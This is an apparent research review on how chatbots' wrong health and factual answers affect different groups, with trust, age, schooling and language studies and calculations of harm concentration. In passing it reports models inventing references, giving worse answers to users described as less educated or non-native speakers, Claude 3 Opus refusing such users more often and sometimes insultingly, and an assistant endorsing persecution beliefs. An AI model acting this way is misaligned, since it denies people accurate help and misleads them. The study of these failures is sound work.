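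But noticing the source didn't clearly make people trust the text less. It made them slightly less willing to share it than people who had missed the note (3.3 versus 3.8 out of 7). When participants wrote to a friend about what they had read, only 17 of the 569 messages mentioned AI.

Because all the texts were accurate, the experiment can't show who would have believed a false one. It does show that a warning may be least likely to reach the people who know least about the subject. (Some participants may simply have been inattentive. Several typed random letters when asked to name the source, and people in an online panel have less reason to read carefully than people with a real health problem.)

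### How often chatbots are wrong about health

Over 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to an OpenAI figure in *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). Even a low error rate could therefore affect many people with low health literacy.

The widely reported figure that chatbots give problematic answers to half of all medical questions doesn't measure how often a current assistant misleads somebody who asks an ordinary question. The figure comes from a February 2025 audit of five popular chatbots, which found 30% of 250 answers somewhat problematic and about 20% highly problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. The researchers chose subjects on which misinformation is common and designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misleading advice, as Daily Sabah's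 *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* reports. The models they tested are also old now.

Newer models did much better on ordinary questions about bladder cancer. In September 2026, *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* reported no harmful advice and no direct contradiction of medical guidelines in 100 answers, 20 from each of five models. The true failure rate could still be as high as 3% overall, and as high as 14% for any single model because each gave only 20 answers.

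The main fault was missing information. On a 0-to-3 scale of agreement with the guidelines, GPT-5.5 averaged 2.6 and Google's Gemini averaged 1.5. An omission can be harder to notice than a false statement because the reader has to already know what the answer should include.

References remain a weak point for AI assistants. In an August 2026 test with questions about the skin condition rosacea, *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were invented, as were between 10% and 58% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. A user with good health literacy can catch invented references simply by looking them up, but they may make the answer look more reliable to a user who never checks.

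People who avoid chatbots don't always get better answers elsewhere. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, which used older models, assessors marked 5% of the chatbots' answers about weight-loss surgery as incorrect, compared with 17% of the experts' answers. "Incorrect" included answers that left out key information, so an expert's short reply could count as wrong. Still, people with low health literacy could miss a lot of good information if a warning persuaded them to avoid chatbots altogether.

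People with low health literacy may also misunderstand correct answers. By a standard readability formula, the typical bladder cancer answer from GPT-5.5 required about 13 years of schooling, and the typical answer across all five models required about 17. Adults at Level 1 in literacy can find a clearly marked fact on a single page with few distractions, but a university-level answer may well be too hard for them. A patient who misreads correct advice about when to call a doctor can suffer the same harm as one who believes a fabricated answer, but an experiment that counts only accepted falsehoods would not count that harm.

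## Do age, schooling and language mark out vulnerable groups?

Age and schooling are poor guides to who will believe a fabricated answer. Users are more likely to receive one when they ask in a language, or about a place, that appears little in a model's training text, because models make more mistakes there. The Americans most likely to ask chatbots about their health are young, well educated and well off, although poorer users may have fewer other sources of advice. Very few experiments have compared how often different groups accept wrong AI answers, so much of the evidence on belief comes from studies of news headlines.

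### Who believes false headlines

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, tested the common expectation that older adults and people with little schooling are the easiest to fool. They pooled the raw data from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements about headlines. Participants accepted 69% of the true headlines and 33% of the false ones, which gives a discernment score of about 0.9 and shows no general leaning towards belief or disbelief.

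The researchers then put all the characteristics into one statistical model, which also allowed for differences between people, headlines and studies. They estimated average discernment at 1.19. The table shows how three of the characteristics changed discernment and the tendency to call headlines true, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Characteristic | Discernment | Tendency to call headlines true |
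|---|---|---|
| Older age | +0.38 (0.29 to 0.47) | −0.19 (−0.24 to −0.14) |
| More education | +0.07 (0.00 to 0.13) | +0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) |
| Higher score on reflection puzzles | +0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) | −0.19 (−0.26 to −0.12) |

Older people were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and they were also more suspicious of headlines in general. Education made almost no difference to this ability. If anything, more educated people were slightly more likely to believe headlines, whether true or false.

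The education result shows only that schooling adds little information about a person once you know how well they reason. Because the model includes reflection scores, it compares people who have different schooling but reason equally well. If people who stay in education longer tend to reason better, the model attributes that advantage to reasoning. A company that knew only its users' schooling might therefore still learn something from it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Educated but easily fooled?*, makes the broader claim that highly educated people are just as likely to fall for misinformation.

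The "older" participants probably include few people in their eighties, since the average participant was 41 and the oldest of the three age bands in the summary starts at 48. Sultan and colleagues also warn that older people who take part in online studies may be unusually good with computers. Who signs up clearly matters, because participants from one recruitment website (MTurk) had a discernment 0.60 higher than those from another (Lucid), a difference equal to half the average discernment.

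Good judgement does not always lead to careful behaviour. Earlier research found that older adults share more false news than younger ones, even though they are better at spotting it when asked. Like people sharing news, people who ask an assistant a question aren't prompted to judge whether what they read is true.

Older people's advantage with headlines may not carry over to AI answers. It could come from decades of following the news, which helps with a headline about a senator but not with a question about two recently approved drugs. Participants also did better (by 0.44) when they could see which outlet had published a headline, but an assistant often blends several sources into one answer. People who are suspicious of headlines aren't necessarily suspicious of chatbots.

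### Age and trust in chatbots

Trust in AI is the most consistent predictor of following wrong answers, but two recent studies found opposite relationships between age and trust. Age is therefore not a clear guide to who is vulnerable.

In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) had 1,485 American adults click to send a mock assistant 20 ready-made questions about health, medicines, careers, travel and cooking, then rate its replies. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, trusted the system least and rated its replies as less accurate than older groups did. Adding a spoken voice made the replies seem more accurate, by about the same amount at every age.

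In a Polish survey, by contrast, young people trusted AI far more than older people did. *Generative AI use before medical visits* surveyed 880 people who had used AI for health questions. Average trust was 4.1 out of 5 among those aged 18 to 24 and 4.2 among those aged 25 to 34, but only 1.8 among those aged 65 or over. The correlation between age and trust was −.76, which is very strong for a survey of attitudes. The researchers recruited people through social media, so the older respondents may not have been typical of their age group.

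The two studies may conflict partly because their questions differed. The Americans rated a system they had just seen, while the Poles gave a general opinion of AI. The countries may also differ. Either way, a company couldn't assume that older users trust its assistant more, or less, than younger users do. Neither study measured whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Older adults who changed their minds

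Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, came closer to measuring acceptance. They gave 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan two well-known moral dilemmas. In one, you can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person. In the other, you have to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Participants judged whether the sacrifice was appropriate, ChatGPT argued for the opposite view, and then they judged again.

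About 32% of participants reversed their judgement in the switch dilemma and 37% in the footbridge dilemma. Older adults seemed somewhat more likely to reverse theirs, and their ratings shifted significantly more than the students' in the switch dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, older adults who scored lower on a standard intelligence test were more likely to side with ChatGPT.

This suggests that declining mental ability may matter more than age itself, which fits the finding that fluid intelligence protected people in Shaw and Nave's first study. But the evidence is weak. The intelligence effect appeared in only one dilemma, the researchers hadn't registered their predictions in advance, and everyone saw a counterargument, so some people might have changed their minds anyway. The dilemmas also have no right answer, so a reversal isn't a mistake.

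General trust in AI didn't predict who reversed. This is weak evidence against the puzzle experiments, because a moral dilemma has no correct answer for a trusted adviser to supply. The experiment was also too small to reliably detect odds ratios below about 3.5, by the researchers' calculation. It could easily have missed a ratio of 2, which would raise the share of people who reverse from 30% to 46%. People who were less sure of their first judgement did reverse more often, as in the experiment by Wu and colleagues.

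No one in the Japanese study had dementia. People with dementia or mild cognitive impairment might be easier to mislead, but they may also use AI less. In a British study, *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia*, they were less confident than healthy older adults about using generative AI on their own (average rating 4.0 versus 4.7) and felt less able to phrase questions. Low confidence may keep some people from using AI and so from seeing its wrong answers, but it could make those who do use an assistant more willing to defer to it.

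### Age and schooling in an experiment with wrong answers

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026), 917 British and American adults answered questions about short news videos. All of them could watch the videos, and two of the three groups could also ask an assistant that had access to the videos. For one of those two groups, the assistant gave right answers in the first two rounds and plausible wrong ones in the third.

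When people in that third round relied on the assistant instead of watching the relevant part of the video, about 20% of their answers were correct. People who had watched it did only 5 to 9 percentage points worse than people without an assistant. Confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 throughout.

The researchers also found that, of age, gender, education and politics, only politics predicted accuracy. Participants who called themselves conservative, or chose "other", did slightly worse. People over 50 were more confident than younger ones but no more accurate.

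This analysis didn't test whether age and schooling affect who believes a wrong answer. It combined all three rounds and all three groups, but the assistant gave deliberately wrong answers to only one group in one round, about a ninth of the data. The results therefore mostly show who was good at answering questions about videos. Finding out who was easier to mislead would require checking whether the wrong answers lowered accuracy more in some age groups than in others. The researchers have released their data, so somebody could do this without running a new experiment.

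Being young and at university doesn't make people immune. The first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* used psychology students with an average age of 21.6. Some had four conversations in which the assistant was right, then a fifth about the question they had been least sure of. When the assistant argued for the wrong answer in the fifth conversation, the students' confidence moved towards that answer by an average of 46 points. Across all the fifth conversations in this condition, whether the assistant was right or wrong, the average shift towards its answer was 45 points. So these students showed no sign of telling good arguments from bad ones, although only 24 of them heard an argument for a wrong answer.

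People with little schooling are largely missing from this research, so it can't show much about how vulnerable they are. Most participants in the experiment by Wu and colleagues had a degree, and everyone in the Japanese study had at least finished secondary school.

### Children

Children believe wrong AI answers for reasons that also mislead adults, and it isn't clear that they believe more of them than adults do. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) describes earlier research in which middle school pupils found an inaccurate ChatGPT answer to a technical question convincing because it was well organised. In another case, children trusted a worked multiplication with a wrong result because the steps looked logical. Children were more likely to trust AI too much when they didn't know the subject.

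*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which children's judgement of machines doesn't improve steadily with age. Children aged 6 to 11 overestimated the intelligence of voice assistants. Older children were less likely to treat machines as human, but more likely to trust the information machines gave them. In one study, school-age children were more sceptical of an inaccurate robot than adults were.

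Ozturk and colleagues had 115 pupils aged 8 to 18 build chatbots and adjust how confident they sounded. Pupils aged 10 to 13 chose a more confident tone than those aged 14 to 18, though these groups had only 24 and 15 pupils respectively. Some pupils deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what the pupils intended. A questionnaire about "trust" may therefore not measure the same thing in children as in adults.

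### Worse answers for some users

Groups can also differ in how many wrong answers they receive, which could matter more than how readily they believe them. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first study followed about 80% of the wrong answers they saw. If that is typical, even a group that believed everything would adopt only a quarter more wrong answers than average. But if an assistant were wrong 15% of the time for one group and 5% for another, the first group would receive three times as many wrong answers.

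*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether models gave worse answers to people who seemed less educated or spoke English as a second language. OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's much smaller Llama 3-8B answered 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. The researchers either put a short biography of an imaginary user before each question or asked it without one.

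All three models did significantly worse on the misconception questions when the biography described a less educated person or a non-native speaker. On the science questions, Claude did worse for less educated users, Llama's drop was less certain, and GPT-4's was small enough to be chance. Accuracy fell most when the user was both less educated and a non-native speaker. Among users described as highly educated, being from Iran or China made little difference to GPT-4's and Llama's accuracy, but Claude did worse for the Iranian users.

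The models also differed in how often they declined to choose an answer.

| Model | Refusals without a biography | Refusals for less educated non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.6% | almost 11% |
| Llama 3-8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

Some of Claude's refusals were insulting. In one, it told the user that the question seemed to lie outside their experience of life in a small village. It answered the same questions correctly for other users.

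A refusal deprives someone of information, but it isn't a fabricated answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of all questions answered correctly, so both refusals and wrong answers lowered it. Claude's extra refusals could have cut its accuracy for this group by up to about 7 percentage points, even if it gave no more false answers. The other two models refused no more often than usual, so their lower accuracy must come from wrong answers.

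### The proposed cause

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the problem may come from training on human ratings. People rating answers on an unfamiliar subject may prefer one that matches what they already believe, even if it is wrong. If the model can also detect signs of a rater's background in their writing, it could learn to give popular misconceptions to people who write in similar ways. The researchers add that the training text may contain prejudice against non-native speakers.

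The results fit this explanation in that accuracy fell more consistently on questions about misconceptions, where a mistaken rater would favour a particular wrong answer, than on science questions. However, the models did better on the science questions overall, which left less room for a difference. The researchers didn't examine any training data, so the cause remains a guess.

The biographies are a bigger weakness. AI models wrote most of them, and the researchers acknowledge that they exaggerate and caricature the people they describe. Some of Claude's replies imitated broken English, which suggests that it sometimes treated the biography as a character to play. Few real users introduce themselves with a life story before asking a science question. (An assistant that remembers details from earlier conversations may have something like a biography to work from, which was one reason for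 the experiment.)

### Tests on newer models

Later work gives good reason to doubt that biographies show how models treat real people. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared stated identity with dialect by asking two small, downloadable models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, for one-sentence completions of 2,219 prompts about race, gender, religion and politics. Some requests began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male". Others signalled identity only by asking for the sentence in African American or Singaporean English.

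Stating an identity made refusals more common, and it made the completions for Black users less similar to the original Wikipedia text. Using a dialect instead reduced refusals to nearly zero and made the completions slightly closer to Wikipedia than those for standard English, but also more negative about sensitive subjects. So an experiment that describes users in biographies could get even the direction of the effect wrong.

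This experiment was also partly artificial, because the researchers wrote the dialect requests themselves and put only the instruction in dialect, leaving the text to be completed in standard English. Similarity to Wikipedia is only a rough sign of accuracy.

Which groups get less accurate answers can also depend on the model and the task. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested predictions of drug side effects for 25 types of user. In a reversal of the 2024 pattern, one medical model, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, was less accurate for people with postgraduate degrees or private insurance than for people with less education or unstable housing.

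Real differences in people's English do seem to affect answer quality. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took writing requests that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots and had a model translate each one into English at several levels of fluency. They scored the English from 1 to 4 on features such as grammar, vocabulary and organisation, and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 downloadable models.

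The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes from the request, but poor vocabulary and organisation did carry over into their responses. Each extra point on one feature of the request raised the quality of the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5, so going from the worst level to the best on that feature would add between 0.1 and 0.4 points. This gain is small, but a person with weak English will usually score low on several features at once.

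Part of this gap may come from meaning lost in translation, since people who checked 100 of the translations rated their faithfulness to the original at 4.1 out of 5. Another AI model scored the responses, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's. More importantly, the requests were for stories, summaries and emails, where a worse response can be clumsy without being false, so these results don't show that people with weak English receive more fabricated answers.

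### Questions in other languages

The evidence is stronger for people who don't use English at all. Berman, Kansal and Liu (2025), in *Facts Do Care About Your Language*, asked several models 54 factual questions at middle and high school level and got worse answers in other languages than in English. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a test of everyday cultural knowledge in which models did well on questions about the United States but much worse on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic, one of the country's main languages. Users in poorer countries who asked about local people, places or organisations often got answers that were based on Western assumptions or entirely made up.

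The account by Kalai and colleagues would predict this, because the training text will mention many facts about an Ethiopian town less often than similar facts about an American one. If so, part of the problem is the subject, not the language. An engineer in Addis Ababa who writes perfect English would still get poor answers about local building rules. The chatbots' mix-ups over British housing rules are a mild version of this problem.

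People who read only a less common language may also find it harder to correct a wrong answer, because they have fewer pages on which to check it. Berman and colleagues cite a figure that about 55% of internet content is in English.

Most of these tests used older or fairly small models, so they don't measure the gap in the leading assistants of late 2026. The ranking of languages probably hasn't changed much, because the amount of text in each still differs enormously. But better models may make few enough errors in every widely spoken language that the difference no longer matters for ordinary questions.

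### Who asks, and who has no one else to ask

In June 2026, 51% of American adults said they used AI chatbots, according to Pew Research Center (2026). In August 2024, when the question was whether people had ever used one, 33% said they had.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) covers the health questions from the same June survey of 3,488 adults. Overall, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, but use varied widely between groups.

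| Group | Use chatbots for health |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 44% |
| Aged 30–49 | 40% |
| Aged 50–64 | 32% |
| Aged 65 or over | 17% |
| High school or less | 23% |
| Some college | 34% |
| College degree | 44% |
| Lower income | 28% |
| Middle income | 33% |
| Upper income | 48% |

Elderly people with little money or schooling, the stereotypical vulnerable users, are relatively unlikely to ask a chatbot about their health. Suppose users with and without degrees ask equally often and get the same share of wrong answers. If graduates accepted half of their wrong answers, people with a high school education or less would have to accept 96% of theirs for both groups to accept the same number of wrong answers per 100 adults.

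That calculation leaves out how often each user asks questions, which the survey didn't report. It also leaves out people who see AI answers without choosing to. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT can still read Google's AI Overviews, and may well tell a pollster that they don't use chatbots.

The survey is even less informative about language. Asian Americans had the highest rate of use of any ethnic group, at 56%, but that figure covers only English speakers. Hispanic adults also used chatbots for health more than white adults did (39% compared with 29%), but ethnicity is a poor guide to the language people ask in.

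Use of chatbots for health differed more by attitude toward AI than by income or schooling. Among adults who were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI, 60% used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned. If excited people also trust the answers more, the group most likely to use chatbots may also be the most likely to believe false answers, which would add to the total harm.

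The effect of a wrong answer also depends on what other sources of advice a person has. About two-thirds of people who used chatbots for health said low or no cost was a reason, and 44% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. A mistake in that decision can be especially serious, because someone who wrongly stays at home doesn't see the doctor who could have corrected it.

Most people still have a source of health information besides AI. PBS reports that in a February 2026 poll by KFF, a health research organisation, about eight in ten American adults had sought health information from a doctor or other professional in the past year, and about three in ten had sought it from AI. But younger and lower-income users had turned to AI to fill gaps in their care. Poorer people may therefore ask AI less often than richer people but suffer more from each wrong answer.

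People who can't afford an appointment may also gain more from each correct answer. Their realistic alternative to a chatbot may be a web search or a guess, so an assistant that is usually right could leave them better off despite its errors. The surveys can't settle this because they record why people used a chatbot but not what happened afterwards.

Lack of time, as well as money, can keep people from seeing a doctor. An assistant principal in the PBS report, who sometimes works 70 hours a week, regularly uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether an ailment is worth her taking time off for an appointment.

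## Is the harm concentrated in groups that can be identified?

Nobody has measured how the harm from fabricated answers is spread across users, but it is probably spread widely wherever most people believe the errors they see. In an illustrative calculation based on Shaw and Nave's experiments, the 20% of users who trust AI most account for only 26% to 32% of accepted wrong answers. Harm could be much more concentrated where few people believe the errors, or where the same users ask more questions, get worse answers and have more to lose. Even then, a questionnaire would miss many of the users who bear most of the harm.

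### Three separate claims

Someone who says that AI errors mainly hurt vulnerable groups may mean that some groups suffer more on average, that a small group suffers most of the harm, or that someone could identify that group beforehand. Each of these can be true without the others.

Suppose half of all users accept 60% of wrong answers, the other half accept 50%, and they are alike in every other way. The two halves clearly differ, but the more credulous half suffers only 55% of the harm.

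Suppose 10,000 people are equally careful, and each has a 1% chance of serious harm from a wrong answer in any given year. About 100 of them will suffer all the harm that year, purely by chance. Nothing about those 100 could have identified them in advance, and about 99 of them will escape harm the next year. A collection of bad cases therefore can't show by itself that the victims differed from other users beforehand.

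The simplest measure of concentration is the share of harm that falls on a given share of users, such as the worst-off fifth. Economists often use the Gini coefficient, which takes everybody into account and is best known as a measure of income inequality. For five equal groups, ordered from the least harm to the most, with shares s₁ to s₅ of the total:

**Gini coefficient = 0.4 × (s₁ + 2s₂ + 3s₃ + 4s₄ + 5s₅) − 1.2**

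It is 0 if every fifth suffers 20% of the harm and 0.8 if one fifth suffers all of it.

Both measures depend on how we rank the users. If we rank them by the harm they suffered, some of the concentration we measure will be due to luck, as with the 100 victims above. To measure only the concentration that a company could act on, we can rank users by something known beforehand, such as their trust in AI.

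### Many people at modest risk

In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) distinguished why some people get a disease and others don't from why the disease is as common as it is. He argued that many people at modest risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk.

One of his examples was Down's syndrome. In his figures, a mother aged 45 or over was about 50 times as likely as a mother under 30 to have an affected baby. But mothers under 30 had 78% of all babies, so they had 51% of the affected ones, while mothers aged 40 or over had only 13% of the affected ones.

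Rose also pointed out that a cause that affects everybody can't explain why some people fall ill and others don't. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, a comparison of people with and without lung cancer would miss smoking and find only differences in susceptibility. Research on who believes AI errors has a similar limitation. When every participant gets the same fluent wrong answers, trust may explain why one participant accepts more of them than another, but not why acceptance is so high overall.

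Walsh, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, tested Rose's argument on about 30,000 people in Norfolk, England, whose health records covered up to 29 years. They calculated each person's dementia risk at the start using several existing risk scores. Even with the score that captured the most cases, the fifth of people at highest risk accounted for only 31.9% of later cases. Only about 20% of that fifth developed dementia, compared with 12.5% of everyone in the study.

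Rose's argument doesn't apply to every problem. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out that if most cases arise in a high-risk group, it can be more efficient to concentrate on that group. For example, in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot describes a study of British civil servants in which 95% of those who died of lung cancer were smokers. Yet age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals, because most smokers don't die of lung cancer. So even when nearly all the harm falls on a group that is easy to identify, it can be very hard to predict which of its members will be harmed.

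### Fifths of users, ranked by trust

Trust is the obvious characteristic to try when identifying who is most vulnerable to AI errors, because it is a more consistent predictor of who follows wrong answers than any measure of thinking. The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of real-world harm.

In Shaw and Nave's first study, participants who opened the chat followed 79.8% of the wrong answers, and each standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of following one by 3.47. Suppose, then, that a person with average trust accepts 80% of wrong answers. That means odds of 4. For somebody whose trust is z standard deviations above average:

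**odds of acceptance = 4 × 3.47ᶻ**

**acceptance rate = odds ÷ (1 + odds)**

One standard deviation above average, the odds are 13.9 and the acceptance rate is 93%. One standard deviation below, they are 1.15 and 54%.

If trust follows a bell curve, the boundaries between the fifths lie 0.84 and 0.25 standard deviations below the average, and the same distances above it. The second column of the table shows the average acceptance rate within each fifth. If each fifth sees 100 wrong answers, users accept 372 of the 500, and the most trusting fifth accounts for 95 of those accepted, or about 26%.

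| Users, by trust in AI | Wrong answers accepted | Share of all accepted errors | Questions taken to the chatbot | Share of accepted errors, counting chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least trusting fifth | 42% | 11% | 36% | 8% |
| Second fifth | 67% | 18% | 46% | 15% |
| Middle fifth | 80% | 21% | 53% | 20% |
| Fourth fifth | 88% | 24% | 59% | 25% |
| Most trusting fifth | 95% | 26% | 69% | 32% |

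The last two columns add the fact that trusting people also used the chatbot more. When the assistant had a wrong answer ready, participants opened the chat for about 53% of puzzles, and each standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of opening it by 1.64. Take 100 such puzzles for each fifth. The most trusting fifth open the chat for 69 of them and accept about 66 wrong answers. All five fifths together accept about 208, so the share of the most trusting is 66 ÷ 208, or about 32%. (Multiplying the rounded percentages for a fifth gives a slightly different number, because trust also varies within each fifth.)

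A perfect safeguard that reached only the most trusting fifth of users would miss about two thirds of the accepted errors. The Gini coefficient is 0.14 for acceptance alone and 0.23 when chatbot use is included.

Trust has a large effect in this calculation, but it can't concentrate the harm much because nearly everyone accepts most wrong answers. If the most trusting fifth accepted all of theirs instead of 95%, their share would rise by only one percentage point. In general:

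**largest possible share of accepted errors = share of users ÷ overall acceptance rate**

With an overall acceptance rate of about 75%, no fifth of users can account for more than 27% of accepted errors unless they also see more wrong answers than others. The exact odds ratio therefore hardly matters here. Across its 95% confidence interval of 1.79 to 6.73, the most trusting fifth's share, before accounting for chatbot use, only rises from about 23% to 28%.

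### When few people believe the errors

Harm becomes concentrated among the most trusting users if most people reject wrong answers. Suppose a person with average trust accepts only 5% of wrong answers and the odds ratio stays at 3.47. Acceptance is then about 1%, 3%, 5%, 9% and 24% from the least trusting fifth to the most trusting. With equal use of the chatbot, the most trusting fifth would account for about 57% of accepted errors. Their greater use raises this to about 63%.

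The same effect of trust can thus produce a widespread problem or a fairly concentrated one, depending on how convincing the average person finds the errors. In Denecke and Gabarron's experiment, participants judged the wrong medical advice to be accurate 23% of the time. If that were the rate at average trust, the most trusting fifth would account for about 44% of accepted errors. This share also depends more on the exact odds ratio when acceptance is low. At 5% acceptance, it ranges from 38% to 67% across the odds ratio's confidence interval.

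Harm is more concentrated here partly because there is much less of it. Users accept 42 of the 500 wrong answers instead of 372, and even the most trusting fifth of users reject about three quarters of the wrong answers they receive.

Some groups do seem to resist AI errors well. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from AI. When a team started with the right answer, the AI misled it in only 1.7% of cases. The share of wrong AI answers that teams accepted is higher than this, because the AI will have been right in many of those cases. If it was wrong in a fifth of them, the teams accepted about 8.5% of its wrong answers. The teams that were best at answering questions weren't the best at using AI, so skill at the task would have been a poor way to identify those who needed help.

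### Several disadvantages at once

Trust affects only two of the five factors that determine the harm, the number of questions and the acceptance rate. Because the factors multiply, small disadvantages on several of them can produce much greater harm.

Suppose that a tenth of users ask twice as many questions as other people, get 1.2 times as many errors per question, accept 90% of them instead of 80%, and suffer twice the damage from each one they accept. Correction works equally well for everyone. Compared with another user, each of them suffers:

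**2 × 1.2 × (90 ÷ 80) × 2 = 5.4 times the harm**

In a group of 100 users, the ten disadvantaged users suffer 5.4 units of harm each, or 54 in total, and the other 90 suffer one unit each. The ten therefore suffer 54 of the 144 units, or 37.5% of the harm. That is nearly four times their share of users, but the other 90 still suffer 62.5% of the harm.

Acceptance contributes the least to this result. If the disadvantaged tenth accepted 80% of wrong answers like everybody else, they would still suffer about 35% of the harm. If acceptance were their only disadvantage, they would suffer 11%. Removing either the extra questions or the extra damage alone would lower their share to about 23%. Most experiments on vulnerability measure acceptance, so they could easily miss a group like this.

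The calculation also applies all four disadvantages to the same people. If each fell on a different tenth of users, no tenth would suffer more than about 16% of the harm. A disadvantage could even be offset, for example if the people who suffer twice the damage from each wrong answer ask half as many questions.

### What usage records show

Records of real conversations show that some kinds of chatbot use are heavily concentrated among a few users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used software to look for signs of emotional involvement in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users who wrote mostly in English. Most showed these signs rarely or never, but the signs were common among the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. A small minority can therefore account for much of a particular risk, though these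 results don't show who believes false answers.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to measuring false beliefs. They used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for their potential to distort a user's view of reality. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to do so. About one in 300 showed signs of a severely vulnerable user, and conversations with more vulnerable users generally had a higher risk of distortion and similar problems.

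These are rates per conversation, though, not per user. If each person has 1,000 conversations, a rate of one in 1,000 could mean that everybody has one such conversation, or that one person in 100 has 100 of them. The first case would call for protecting everyone, while the second would call for finding the few people affected. In some of the conversations, the assistant endorsed elaborate beliefs about persecution, which is a different problem from inventing a date or dose.

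In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reject the common belief that the average person sees a lot of misinformation online. If average exposure is low, a few people who see a great deal can account for much of the total. AI errors may be less concentrated, because people come across them while asking ordinary questions, without seeking out unreliable sources.

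### Why a clear average effect can make a poor test

To protect a vulnerable group specifically, a company would first need a test that identifies the group's members. Medical researchers judge such tests by their detection rate, which is the share of people with the problem whom the test flags, and their false positive rate, which is the share of people without the problem whom it flags.

A risk factor can have a strong average effect and still do badly on both. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio*, give the arithmetic for a yes-or-no characteristic, such as being over 65:

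**odds ratio = [detection rate ÷ (1 − detection rate)] × [(1 − false positive rate) ÷ false positive rate]**

With an odds ratio of 3, which most researchers would call strong, a test that flags 10% of unaffected people finds only 25% of affected people. To find 80% of affected people, it would have to flag 57% of unaffected people.

For a trait that varies by degree, such as trust, the problem is overlap. The average trust score may be clearly higher among people who accept an error than among those who reject it, but many people in both groups have similar scores. No cut-off separates them well. If scores follow a bell curve of the same width in each group, the gap between the two averages is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, measured in standard deviations. At a false positive rate of 5%:

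**detection rate = Φ(ln(odds ratio) − 1.645)**

Here Φ converts a position on the bell curve into the share of people below it. The table applies this formula to some of the odds ratios for AI errors and false headlines, and includes two medical examples from *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores* (Hingorani, 2025). For AI, a "case" is a wrong answer that somebody accepts.

| Test | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Cases found at 5% false positives |
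|---|---|---|
| A useless test | 1 | 5% |
| Bullshit receptivity, for false political headlines | 1.2 | 7% |
| A 2018 genetic score for heart disease | 1.49 | 11% |
| Low need for cognition, for wrong puzzle answers | 2.2 | 19% |
| Trust in AI, for wrong puzzle answers (Study 1) | 3.47 | 34% |
| Trust in AI, for wrong puzzle answers (all studies) | 4.36 | 43% |
| A good screening test | 12 | 80% |

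Trust has a much higher detection rate than the typical genetic score, but it would still miss more than half of the accepted errors. *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification* (Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues, 2023) examined 926 genetic scores and found a median detection rate of 11%.

A test of this quality would do little to protect the disadvantaged tenth of users, who suffer 37.5% of the harm. Suppose it finds 34% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. In a group of 1,000 users, it would flag 34 disadvantaged people and 45 others. These 79 people suffer about 16% of all the harm, so even a perfect safeguard for them would leave about 84% of it in place.

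Medical screening also differs because a person usually either develops a disease or doesn't, while a regular user of AI sees wrong answers repeatedly. If someone sees ten wrong answers in a year and has only a 20% chance of believing each, they have an 89% chance of believing at least one. A test can predict who will believe more errors than other people, but over a year or two nearly every regular user will probably have believed some.

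### Which numbers are measured

Only some of the numbers in these calculations come from experiments.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance at average trust | 80% | Measured as an average over all participants who opened the chat |
| Effect of trust on acceptance | Odds ratio 3.47 | Measured |
| Chatbot use at average trust | 53% | Measured as an average over all participants with access |
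| Effect of trust on chatbot use | Odds ratio 1.64 | Measured |
| Low acceptance | 5% | Assumed |
| Trust follows a bell curve | – | Assumed |
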